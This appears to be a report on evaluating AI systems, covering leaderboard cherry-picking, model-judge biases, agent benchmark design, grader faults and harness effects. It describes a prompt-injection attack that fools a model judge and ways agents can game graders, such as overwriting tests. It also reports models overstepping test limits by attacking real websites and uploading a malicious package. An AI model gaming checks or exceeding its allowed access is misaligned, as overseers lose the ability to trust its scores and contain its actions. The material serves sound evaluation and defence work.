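A company can also gain by choosing which model to enter. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena let some companies test many unreleased versions and publish only the score of the one they preferred. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4. Several of them worked at Cohere, which also enters models in Arena.

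Picking the highest of many scores raises the published score partly through luck. When the researchers entered the same model twice under different names, it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. The rest of the gain comes from real differences between versions. Two versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Arena replied that the two scores for the same model had overlapping confidence intervals, that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could test several versions if Arena had capacity. It estimated the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. It also objected to a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions, because the researchers had chosen the spread between versions arbitrarily. Elsewhere, their paper reports a gain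 of about 50 points from 20 versions, so neither figure is very reliable.

A rough calculation supports Arena's position on luck. With 3,000 votes against equal opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 identical models would on average score about 14 points too high. But new votes don't remove the advantage a developer gets from choosing among 27 versions when a rival has only one. Arena considers this choice a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response skipped over the cherry-picking.

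Whether the chosen version is the best depends on what the votes measure. Arena described the Llama 4 entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025) and had to add the publicly released version separately. Singh and colleagues also found that making Arena data 70% of a model's fine-tuning mix raised its win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts graded by a model judge, so the result doesn't measure gains on Arena itself.

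Arena has since tightened its rules. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, if a developer tested more than ten versions in parallel, the score stays "provisional" until the released model has 2,000 new votes. Arena's April 2026 policy (Arena, 2026) requires developers to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and Arena removes a model if they differ. These rules address lucky scores and substituted models, but they don't make companies publish the scores of rejected versions, which was the first recommendation in *The Leaderboard Illusion*.

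### What model judges reward

Collecting enough human votes can take weeks, so developers use model judges for most routine comparisons. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including leading models of April 2026. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose the first position exactly half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of half, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by 12.5 points and Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. Qwen 3 8B was also the most consistent judge when it saw the same pair again, because it repeated the same mistake.

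Longer answers had almost no advantage with any of the 21 judges, a clear change from studies in 2023. The researchers used a single prompt and turned the models' reasoning off, so results could differ with other set-ups. Judges may also favour text that resembles their own. A 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, cited by Norman and colleagues, found that models recognise and favour their own output. A judge from a different family than the models under test is therefore safer.

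Overconfidence is harder to catch. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), seven judges assessed whether claims went beyond their evidence, before and after small edits to the claims. Three people had confirmed which edits should change the verdict. When an edit only reordered a sentence or changed its format, which should make no difference, judges kept their verdict 94.5% of the time. When an edit made the claim go beyond its evidence, they changed their verdict only 31.9% of the time.

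Judges were worst at noticing stronger wording. Extending a claim to a new domain changed 44.5% of verdicts, but removing a hedge, as in changing "may improve" to "improves", changed only 21.0%. The researchers had set the judges' cut-offs to keep verdicts stable under harmless edits. Looser cut-offs would catch more overclaiming but also raise more false alarms. A model that drops its caveats will often get the same verdict, though the experiment doesn't show that judges prefer confident answers.

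### High marks for answers with no content

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a "null model" that returns the same text for every question. The text imitated the layout of the judge's prompt. It told the judge to ignore the answers above, then supplied a fake instruction to output nothing, along with two empty answers. The judge, a version of GPT-4, treated the fake instruction and answers as the real ones and chose the null model.

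This text, with a prefix tuned by trial and error, had a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real model. It also scored 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. Texts containing only self-praise won less than 1% of comparisons, so the high scores came from the judge misidentifying where the answer ended, not from flattery.

Model judges can accept responses that contain no answer, even when they have the correct answer to compare with. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a model in reinforcement learning began writing only openers such as "Thought process:" and the judge kept rewarding it. They then tried ten such responses, including a single colon and a blank space, on several judges. On one set of questions, Llama 3 70B accepted them 66% of the time on average, Qwen2.5 72B 51% and GPT-4o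 10%. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 accepted them less than 1% of the time, although on another set o1 accepted "Thought process:" 10.8% of the time.

The researchers largely fixed the problem by training a judge on 20,000 opening sentences labelled as wrong, along with 160,000 ordinary examples. The new judge accepted almost none of the ten responses and still agreed closely with people on real answers. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) replaced students' answers with fixed texts, some of them imitating the grading prompt, and its judge rejected more than 90%. The judge and task were different from those in the 2024 attack, so this result doesn't show that the older benchmarks are now safe.

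### Checking a judge against experts

To validate a judge, an evaluator draws a sample of answers from the real test, covering every model and type of question. At least two experts then grade the sample independently, without seeing the judge's verdicts, which could influence their grades. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts found 96% of the automated grading acceptable or mainly acceptable, yet the judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.54 with scores that people had given independently.

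The next step is to measure how much the experts agree with each other, because a model judge can hardly be expected to agree with them more closely. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) notes that agreement between physicians on HealthBench ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A judge whose agreement with the experts is near that level may be limited by the difficulty of the task.

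Raw agreement can be very misleading. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) reports a judge that matched its researchers on 102 of 105 descriptions. It had passed every description and missed all three inaccurate ones. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each assigned verdicts at random in its usual proportions. For that judge, chance agreement is also 102/105, so κ is 0. If a judge and an expert each pass 80% of answers and agree on 85%, chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, and κ is 0.53.

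Kappa (κ) figures also need care. Norman and colleagues report that judges with about 85% agreement on MT-Bench have a κ of only about 0.48. Ties probably explain much of the gap, because the 85% leaves out comparisons that people called ties, while κ appears to include them. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance, but with three equally common labels, 85% agreement would give a κ of 0.78.

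Recent studies found very different levels of agreement between model judges and people. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared model judges with five experts, and *BLUEX v2* (2026) compared a model judge with two reviewers of Brazilian entrance-exam answers. *RECITE* (2026) used ten experts to check GPT-4o's grading of revised eligibility criteria. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 as a judge of a chatbot's answers about student policies.

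| Study and what the judge graded | κ, judge with people | κ, people with each other |
|---|---|---|
| *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*: three scores for proposed laws | 0.77 to 0.84 | 0.62 to 0.91 |
| *BLUEX v2*: rubric criteria | 0.64 and 0.69 | 0.82 |
| *RECITE*: 0–4 scale | 0.69 | 0.53 to 0.82 |
| *Unjamming Deferrals*: support from source documents | 0.40 | – |
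| *Unjamming Deferrals*: correctness | 0.14 | – |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because some studies give partial credit for near misses. With a plain yes-or-no verdict, κ in *RECITE* was only 0.29. Agreement also depends on whether the judge is compared with one rater or with a majority. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a test on language teaching, the judge reached 0.75 against the majority of human raters, while individual raters agreed with one another at only 0.36 on a similar measure. A majority vote smooths out individual disagreements, so the judge wasn't necessarily better than a single rater. Even so, GPT-5.4's poor result on correctness shows that even a recent, capable model needs checking as a judge on each new task.

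After that, the evaluator should break the errors down by type of answer and by model, because overall agreement doesn't show whether a judge is more lenient toward one model. The judges in *BLUEX v2* and *Unjamming Deferrals* were both too generous. Suppose a judge passes 95% of good answers from any model, but 30% of bad answers from a fluent model and 10% from a terse one. If 60% of the fluent model's answers are good, it scores 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 30%, or 69%. If 65% of the terse model's answers are good, it scores about 65% and ranks below the fluent model, even though more of its answers are good.

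An evaluator should test the judge on answers known to be bad, including an empty response, a stock opener, a fluent answer to another question, text that imitates the judge's prompt, and a good answer with one crucial fact changed. The evaluator should also show the judge each pair of answers in both orders. A judge that fails these tests may still agree with people fairly often, since Chen and colleagues found that a predictor using only the surface form of the answers reproduced 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes.

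All of this applies only to the judge and models in the sample. The MedJUDGE review recommends fixing the judge's version, regularly rerunning it on cases with known results, and investigating any deviation above 5%. A new judge needs full validation again, and it should regrade old answers before anyone compares them with new ones. A new model under test needs a fresh sample, because it may make mistakes that earlier models did not.

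### When preference is the right target

Sometimes a developer wants to measure preference itself, for instance when choosing a chatbot's tone or how much detail it should give. Lambert says laboratories still use human comparisons for qualities that benchmarks can't measure. In these cases, the voters should resemble the product's users and see the kinds of request those users make.

People's preferences are a poor measure of correctness when they can't easily check the answer. In *RSI Arena* (2026), human ratings of ten models correlated at 0.78 with answer length but only 0.10 with scores on the AIME 2026 maths contest. Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate link with AIME scores, and people may not have asked many maths questions, but they were clearly not ranking the models by mathematical ability.

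A model judge that predicts people's preferences well may still be a bad choice for checking facts. Norman and colleagues compared 21 judges with human preferences on MT-Bench, and Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth. It ranked 20th on JudgeBench, where the labels record whether answers are objectively correct.

If a question has a reference answer, it is usually better to check responses against it than to ask judges which response they prefer. Professional work needs to be compared by experts in the field. Many products need tests of both correctness and preference. A bank could first use a rubric that its staff have checked to reject any version of its chatbot that gives wrong information about fees too often, and then let customers choose between the remaining versions.

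## Designing tasks and test environments for agents

An agent that corrects a customer's order works in the shop's database. To test it, an evaluator needs a request, a working copy of the shop, and a way to grade the result. If the copy has a fault, the evaluator can easily mistake it for the agent's error.

### The parts of an agent test

| Part | What it covers | Example for a web shop |
|---|---|---|
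| Instruction | The request and the rules that apply | "Change the jacket in order 1041 to size L" |
| Starting state | Files, databases, websites and the date | Order 1041, paid and unshipped |
| Tools | Actions open to the agent | Look up an order, edit it, charge a card |
| Harness | Software that builds the prompts, passes on tool calls and controls what the model remembers | A loop that shows the model its last 20 messages |
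| Limits | Time, tokens, tool calls, memory | At most 30 tool calls |
| Grader | Whatever turns the result into a score | A program that inspects the final database |

Each attempt at a task leaves a transcript (the full record of messages and tool calls) and an outcome (the final state of the environment). An agent can report success in the transcript without achieving it. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a flight-booking agent tells the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Anthropic advises grading what the agent produced rather than the steps it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not expect.

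### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, give two conditions that an agent test has to meet:

- Task validity: an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested.
- Outcome validity: the grader reports success if and only if the agent really completed the task.

A task may have a shortcut that lets a weak agent pass, or an obstacle that stops a capable one. The grader may also pass bad work or fail good work.

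The paper turns these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applies it to ten widely used, openly available benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in how they reported results. These proportions may not hold for companies' private tests.

One of the ten was τ-bench, which tests agents in airline and retail customer service. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that did nothing therefore scored 38% on the airline tasks, while one based on GPT-4o scored 35%. Zhu and colleagues describe this as a task fault in one place and a grading fault in another. Both descriptions fit, because the obvious fix is to require the agent to tell the customer which rule prevents the change,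 and that alters both the task and the grader.

### Checking the task before testing the agent

The instruction has to contain everything the grader will check. According to Anthropic, an audit of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench found a type of task that broke this rule. The instruction asked for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests looked for it in one particular place. El Filali and Bedar say such a task measures guesswork. Anthropic suggests checking that two experts could do the task themselves and would independently agree on whether a given result passes.

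A faulty instruction can reverse a ranking. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, found that several of its tasks asked agents to reach a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it. Models that stopped at the stated score failed, so models that ignored it did better.

The designer should also write a reference solution, a known answer that passes the grader, and ideally a program that carries it out automatically. This shows that the task can be solved with the tools provided, but the instruction may still leave out something the solution's writer already knew, such as where to save the script. Someone who has seen only the instruction should therefore attempt the task too. If a leading model fails all 100 attempts at a task, Anthropic considers a broken task the most likely explanation.

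Several small faults can add up to a misleading score. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. An Anthropic researcher found ambiguous instructions, tasks whose random results nobody could reproduce exactly, and a grader that marked 96.12 wrong because the reference answer was 96.124991. After repairs and a switch to a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. Anthropic doesn't separate how much of the 53-point gain came from the repairs and how much from the new harness.

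An agent's tools need the same scrutiny. Zhu and colleagues recommend telling the agent which software versions it has, checking that outside services are available and won't block it for making too many requests, and stopping the evaluation if a service fails. Request limits on the websites in WebArena, a benchmark of browser tasks, had prevented agents from completing tasks they might otherwise have managed.

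Every attempt should start from a clean copy of the environment. KernelBench, which tests agents on writing fast code for graphics processors, left the correct results in the processor's memory, where an agent's program could read them. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an advantage by examining the version history left by earlier attempts. Leftover data can also lower scores. If one attempt fills the disk, the next ten may fail for the same reason, and the evaluator can no longer treat the attempts as independent when calculating a standard error.

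The agent must have no access to the answers or the tests. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive on the machine where the agent worked. An agent without the password could still list and overwrite the archive's contents, so it could replace every test with one that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the jobs. Copying the tests onto the machine only after the agent has finished prevents this.

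The environment should also stay the same after release. OSWorld tests agents on operating a computer, and some of its tasks used live websites. When Zhu and colleagues examined OSWorld's Chrome section, changes to those sites had broken 13 of its 46 tasks. They estimate that this lowered a leading open agent's score on the section by 28 points, which assumes the agent would have solved all 13 tasks if they had worked.

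Trial runs can expose faults that nobody thought to look for. If agents fail easy tasks and pass hard ones, the easy tasks may be impossible and the hard ones may have shortcuts. In CVE-Bench, agents try to break into web applications, and one of the attacks is to make the application contact a forbidden server. Agents passed this one suspiciously often because the server was on the same network as they were, so they could contact it themselves. Closing that route lowered their success rates by 10%.

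### A worked example: correcting an order

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an agent can correct orders for a web shop. The first draft of the instruction is "Ana Ruiz ordered the wrong size of jacket. Please fix it."

The database holds two orders from Ruiz with a jacket in them, and the draft gives neither the order nor the right size. It also leaves open whether the agent may charge more for the new jacket. If the test included a simulated customer, the agent could ask, and asking would be part of the task. Here nobody is there to answer, so the evaluator rewrites the instruction:

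"Customer 207, Ana Ruiz, wants size L instead of M for the jacket in order 1041, and agrees to pay up to 5 euros more. Follow the shop's policy and send the customer a message saying what you did."

The policy, which the agent can read, allows changes to unshipped orders within 14 days of purchase. The agent may edit the order, or cancel it and create a complete replacement, but either way it must settle any difference in price. If the new size is out of stock, the agent must leave the order unchanged and tell the customer.

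The starting state is:

- order 1041, placed on 1 March: a jacket in size M for 80 euros and a scarf for 20 euros, paid and unshipped
- order 1038, from the same customer: the same jacket in size M, already shipped
- available stock: four jackets in size M and three in size L, which costs 84 euros
- the date, fixed at 3 March.

Without the fixed date, the task would become impossible two weeks after the evaluator wrote it, since the policy would forbid the change.

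The policy allows two routes, so there are two acceptable end states:

| Item | Agent edits the order | Agent replaces the order |
|---|---|---|
| Order 1041 | Jacket in L and scarf, 104 euros | Cancelled |
| New order | None | Jacket in L and scarf, 104 euros, same address |
| Payments | 4 euros charged | 100 euros refunded, 104 euros charged |
| Available jackets | Five in M, two in L | Five in M, two in L |
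| Message to customer | Describes the change correctly | Describes the change correctly |
| All other records | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The comparison ignores timestamps and the new order's number because these can differ between correct solutions. The last row matters because an agent might also "correct" order 1038. Zhu and colleagues recommend checking the parts of the environment that the agent should have left alone as well as those it should have changed.

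Before testing any agent, the evaluator writes a reference solution for each of the two routes and confirms that both pass. An agent that does nothing should fail, and so should a script that adds the size L jacket without removing the size M. The list of end states stays on a separate machine, and every attempt gets a fresh copy of the database. If the payment tool breaks down, the software marks the attempt as invalid and repeats it.

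The evaluator then adds a second task in which size L is out of stock. The orders should now stay unchanged, so a grader that checked only the orders would pass an idle agent, as τ-bench did. If the grader also requires an accurate message, the idle agent fails. Using both tasks also catches an agent that changes every order it sees. Anthropic had a similar problem with web search in Claude, so it tested both questions that needed a search and questions that didn't, such as who founded Apple.

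The list of end states may still be incomplete. On a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the designers had planned for, but the test marked it as a failure. If an agent did something similar in the web shop, the evaluator would have to decide whether the shop would welcome the solution, and then either add the end state to the list or add a sentence to the policy forbidding it.

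### Drawing tasks from real work

Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures, using bug reports and support requests. This is an efficient way to find problems to fix, but it gives a poor estimate of how often the agent succeeds in use. Suppose 90% of a shop's requests are routine, and the agent handles 98% of those but only half of the difficult ones. It would succeed on about 93% of all requests but score only 74% on a test in which half the requests were difficult. To estimate the success rate in use, an evaluator has to sample requests at random or weight the results for each kind by how common it is.

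Many benchmarks don't use real tasks. El Filali and Bedar report that Ofir Press, one of the creators of SWE-bench, judges a benchmark by whether a system that solved it would make a person more productive. SWE-bench meets this criterion because its tasks are bug reports from real software projects, but a multiple-choice medical question doesn't, because doctors treating patients aren't given a list of answers to choose from.

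Real work is often hard to grade, and making it gradable changes it. *GDPevo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) documents this process unusually well. The benchmark tests whether agents learn from practice. AI agents built its business tasks from existing collections of real work, including GDPval. The pipeline accepts a scenario only if its rules are measurable, complete and deterministic, so that a program can check the result. In one scenario, the agent being tested verifies a customer's account, diagnoses a fault, carries out a repair and records what it did, following company rules at each step, such as which readings count as a fault.

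This selection keeps invoice audits and compliance checks but removes work with incomplete rules, such as calming an angry customer or noticing that a request makes no sense. A high score is therefore evidence that an agent can learn and apply a company's written conventions, but weaker evidence that it could do the job of the person who normally applies them.

The pipeline also selects for difficulty. It keeps a group of tasks only if a trial agent scores roughly 40–60% without practice, gains about 10 to 30 points after practice and stays below 80%. These limits suit a benchmark that needs room to show improvement. But because the pipeline rejected or revised groups where practice didn't help, the benchmark's main result, gains from practice of up to 16.4 points, is weak evidence of how much practice helps with business work in general.

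Benchmarks meant to track progress over several years need harder tasks. Press recommends that models start with scores between 0.1% and 10%. But a test this hard leaves out the routine tasks that make up most of the work in many jobs.

GDPevo's automated pipeline produced its second set of 120 tasks in under two days. Six reviewer agents examined each group of tasks, and at least five had to approve it. But all the agents in the pipeline used the same model and harness, so the reviewers may have missed the same faults as the builders. An agent that had all the rules scored only 91.6%. Some of its failures were probably its own mistakes, but reading them would be a good way to find faulty tasks.

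### The same model in different harnesses

A model's score depends on the harness even when the task is perfectly designed, and ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest example. It consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions they needed.

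OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a more detailed comparison for the previous version. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can keep building on it.

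| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, adapted harness | Cost, standard | Cost, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The score depended heavily on the effort setting with the standard harness, where low effort did worse than none, but hardly at all with the adapted harness. The adapted harness was also cheaper at every setting and used 49% fewer tokens on games that the model solved with both. The standard harness probably made the model work out again what it had already understood.

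The choice of harness also determines whether the benchmark can still distinguish between models. From GPT-6 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the best score rose by 7.6 points with the standard harness but by only 0.1 with the adapted one, where it was already near the maximum.

OpenAI had noticed the problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose low scores on ARC-AGI-3 puzzled the company because the model had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score tripled when OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and turned on compaction. GPT-5.6 Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of GPT-6 Astra later showed a large effect in the same direction.

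The effect extends beyond OpenAI's models. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its software and 30.16% without it. This is weaker evidence because it comes from the harness's maker, and the comparison would be misleading if the two scores came from different sets of games.

A harness can add abilities as well as remove obstacles. In a third set-up, called PRO-LONG, GPT-6 Astra could write and run code. For a maze game, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the movements of patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of a model and its tools, and notes that the human players had no such help.

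Time limits like Terminal-Bench's can also change how models compare. If a task requires 60,000 tokens of output and the limit is 15 minutes, a model that produces 100 tokens a second finishes in 10 minutes. A model that produces 50 a second would need 20 minutes, so it fails even if its solution would have been just as good. Speed also depends on the provider's hardware and how busy it is, so the same model could pass at night and fail in the afternoon. Anyone comparing scores from version 2.0, which predates the recalibrated limits, should check how many attempts ran out of time. A time limit is appropriate for a claim about usefulness to someone who is waiting, but a claim about ability is better tested with a limit on tokens or tool calls.

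### Choosing the harness for the decision

ARC Prize now publishes both scores because they measure different things. The standard harness shows how models compare through the same minimal interface, and the adapted one shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. The standard harness is still unfair in one sense, since a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when the harness discards that reasoning. ARC Prize argues that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under minimal conditions anyway.

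For most other decisions, the right choice follows from who will use the system:

- A researcher who wants to know whether a change to a model helped should keep the harness fixed and change only the model.
- A company updating its own agent should test it in the harness its customers use. Anthropic recommends that the agent in the test work in roughly the same way as the one in production.
- A buyer choosing between finished products should run each in its recommended harness, with the same budget of money or time.
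- A safety team should use the best harness it can build or find for each model, because a determined user would do the same.

Weak elicitation is most dangerous for the safety team. If the ARC-AGI-3 games were a hazardous task and a developer had promised to hold back any model that scored above 50%, GPT-6 Astra would have been released after scoring 17.5% at low effort in the standard harness. At the same effort, it scored 98.0% in the adapted harness. Closing that gap would not have required rare skill, because it came from features that the model's own developer provides.

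To reduce this risk, a safety team can ask the developer for recommended settings and read failed attempts for signs that the harness caused the failure. An agent that repeats completed steps may have lost its memory of them, and one that stops in the middle of a promising attempt may have reached a limit. The team should also raise the budget and test again. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

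A team should use practice tasks to improve its harness and keep the test tasks aside. Otherwise it may build a harness that suits only the test, like the one built by hand for a single ARC-AGI-3 game.

### Keeping the agent inside the test

Agents that act on websites and run code can do real damage during a test. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

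Anthropic's report, quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, explains that the instruction had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The models also lacked the cybersecurity safeguards of released products, since the tests were meant to measure what they could do without them. An open connection and a false statement that there was none were enough for these attacks to happen without any model breaking out of its test environment.

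Other cases involved ordinary web tasks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

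Anthropic has also added a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Anthropic reviewed recent evaluations run inside its own sandbox (an isolated environment) and found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside systems. It did find several configuration mistakes that models had used, but none led to harm outside the sandbox.

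Evaluators elsewhere can take simpler precautions. Before each attempt, a script inside the environment can try to reach an outside address and cancel the run if it connects. If the agent needs a few real websites, the filter should check where each link finally leads, because a shortened link hides its destination. Attempts that a safety system ends early need a separate label in the results, or a model that often triggers the system will merely seem less capable.

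Removing live internet access makes a test safer and easier to repeat, and it would have prevented the broken tasks in OSWorld, but it also makes the test less realistic. A recorded copy of a website has no changing search results, and usually no logins, security checks or sudden errors. It also contains only the pages that someone recorded. An agent that takes a different but sensible route reaches a missing page and fails, so using a copy can also reduce task validity.

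A copy without restrictions would also hide the behaviour that led Anthropic to cut off access. Claude could work around fees and submit sensitive forms only because real websites have them. Designers can build such features into the copy, for example a form that the agent has no permission to send or a document behind a payment page. They can then count how often agents violate these restrictions, and the test affects nobody. To test abilities that depend on the live web, such as researching this week's news, designers can supplement the recorded test with a small supervised trial in which a person approves every form before the agent submits it.

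## Checking that the grader passes good work and fails bad work

Even a well-designed task produces a wrong score if the grader passes bad work or fails good work. Agent evaluations use five main kinds of grader.

| Grader | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Test program, which runs the agent's code | Wrong results on the inputs it tries | Errors on other inputs, and code that nobody could maintain |
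| Check of the final state of files or a database | A missing booking, or a change to the wrong record | Actions that leave no trace, and good end states that the designer didn't foresee |
| Comparison with a reference answer | A wrong name or figure | Correct answers in another form, and lucky guesses |
| Written criteria, applied by a model or a person | Missing content, unsupported claims, poor tone | Faults that the criteria don't mention |
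| Expert review | Whether a professional would use the work | Errors that appear only when the work runs. Experts also disagree |

Small details determine how well each of these works. A grader that only checks whether an answer contains "refundable" will also accept "not refundable", and an agent can pass by listing every possible answer. Tests of code catch only the errors that their inputs expose. Zhu and colleagues mention a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. If the tests use only negative numbers, a program that always returns zero will pass.

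Many evaluations combine several graders. For research reports, Anthropic suggests checking separately that the sources support the claims, that the report includes key facts, and that the sources are authoritative. If an agent has to satisfy every grader, adding a grader catches more bad work but also rejects more good work. If three graders each pass 95% of good work and make their mistakes independently, only 86% of good work passes all three.

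Anthropic's advice to grade the result rather than the steps suits most tasks, but the steps matter when a rule applies to them. In Anthropic's example of a customer asking for a refund, the grader also checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, because the refund looks the same in the database either way. The steps also affect how many tokens an agent uses. Anthropic tests whether its browser agent chooses the right tool for each page, because reading a page's underlying text is efficient for summarizing Wikipedia but uses far too many tokens on Amazon.

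### How grader errors change a score

Suppose an agent truly succeeds on a share p of the tasks. If the grader passes a share s of good work and a share f of bad work, the observed pass rate is

observed pass rate = s·p + f·(1 − p).

A perfect grader passes all good work (s = 1) and no bad work (f = 0). Suppose an agent succeeds on 40% of tasks, and the grader passes 95% of its good work and 10% of its bad work. Its score is 0.95 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.60, or 44%. A second agent succeeds on only 30% of tasks, but its bad work is more convincing. The grader still passes 95% of its good work but now passes 30% of its bad work. Its score is 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.70, or 49.5%, so the worse agent ranks first.

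The order reverses, as it did with the judge that was lenient toward a fluent model, because f differs between the two agents. If both agents had the same s and f, and s were larger than f, the better agent would still come first on average, but its measured lead would be its real lead multiplied by s − f. With s = 0.95 and f = 0.10, a real lead of 10 points would be measured as 8.5. A grader that has the same s and f for all agents therefore distorts a ranking less than it distorts a claim such as "this agent fixes 44% of bugs".

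Which error matters more depends on how good the agent is. A weak agent produces mostly bad work, so f matters more. With the first grader, an agent that succeeds on 5% of tasks would score about 14%, and two thirds of its passes would be bad work. For a strong agent, s matters more, since an agent that always succeeds would score only 95%.

### Credit for doing nothing, and other faults

Most of the grader faults that Zhu and colleagues measured gave credit for bad work. The agent that scored 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks by doing nothing would also pass 6% of the retail tasks. Four other faults were less obvious:

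| Benchmark | What the grader did | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | Accepted any answer that contained the right text, so an agent could print the whole database | Free passes on 2% of airline and 3.6% of retail tasks |
| WebArena | Ignored irrelevant material around the right answer, and accepted an empty reply when the key was "N/A" | Scores 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| KernelBench | Varied the numbers in its test inputs but never the shape of the arrays or their layout in memory | Share of correct programs about 31 points too high |
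| CVE-Bench | Counted one kind of attack as successful if a pause command appeared in the database's log | Scores 32.5 points too high |

In the CVE-Bench attack, the attacker tells a database to pause if a guess about its contents is true, then checks for a delay to learn whether the guess was right. This works only if the database runs the pause command, but the grader only looked for the command in the log, so an agent could pass by putting it anywhere in a query. Zhu and colleagues report that their repairs to CVE-Bench reduced the overestimate of agents' success rate by 33 percentage points, which cybersecurity experts confirmed.

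The KernelBench figure comes from re-examining programs that an AI system had written, so published results were too high by about that much. The τ-bench figures instead show how much an agent could gain by doing nothing or by printing the database, and an agent that tried to do the tasks would gain less.

### SWE-bench and its human-checked subset

SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark for coding agents, has had both kinds of grader error. Researchers released it in 2023, using the history of 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or a request for a change) that the project has already resolved, and from the pull request that resolved it. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which the project's maintainers review before they merge it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure:

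1. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It doesn't see the tests.
2. The agent writes a patch, meaning a set of changes to the code.
3. Software applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The other passes on the old code and should still pass, which shows that the patch broke nothing.
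4. The patch counts as a success only if every test passes.

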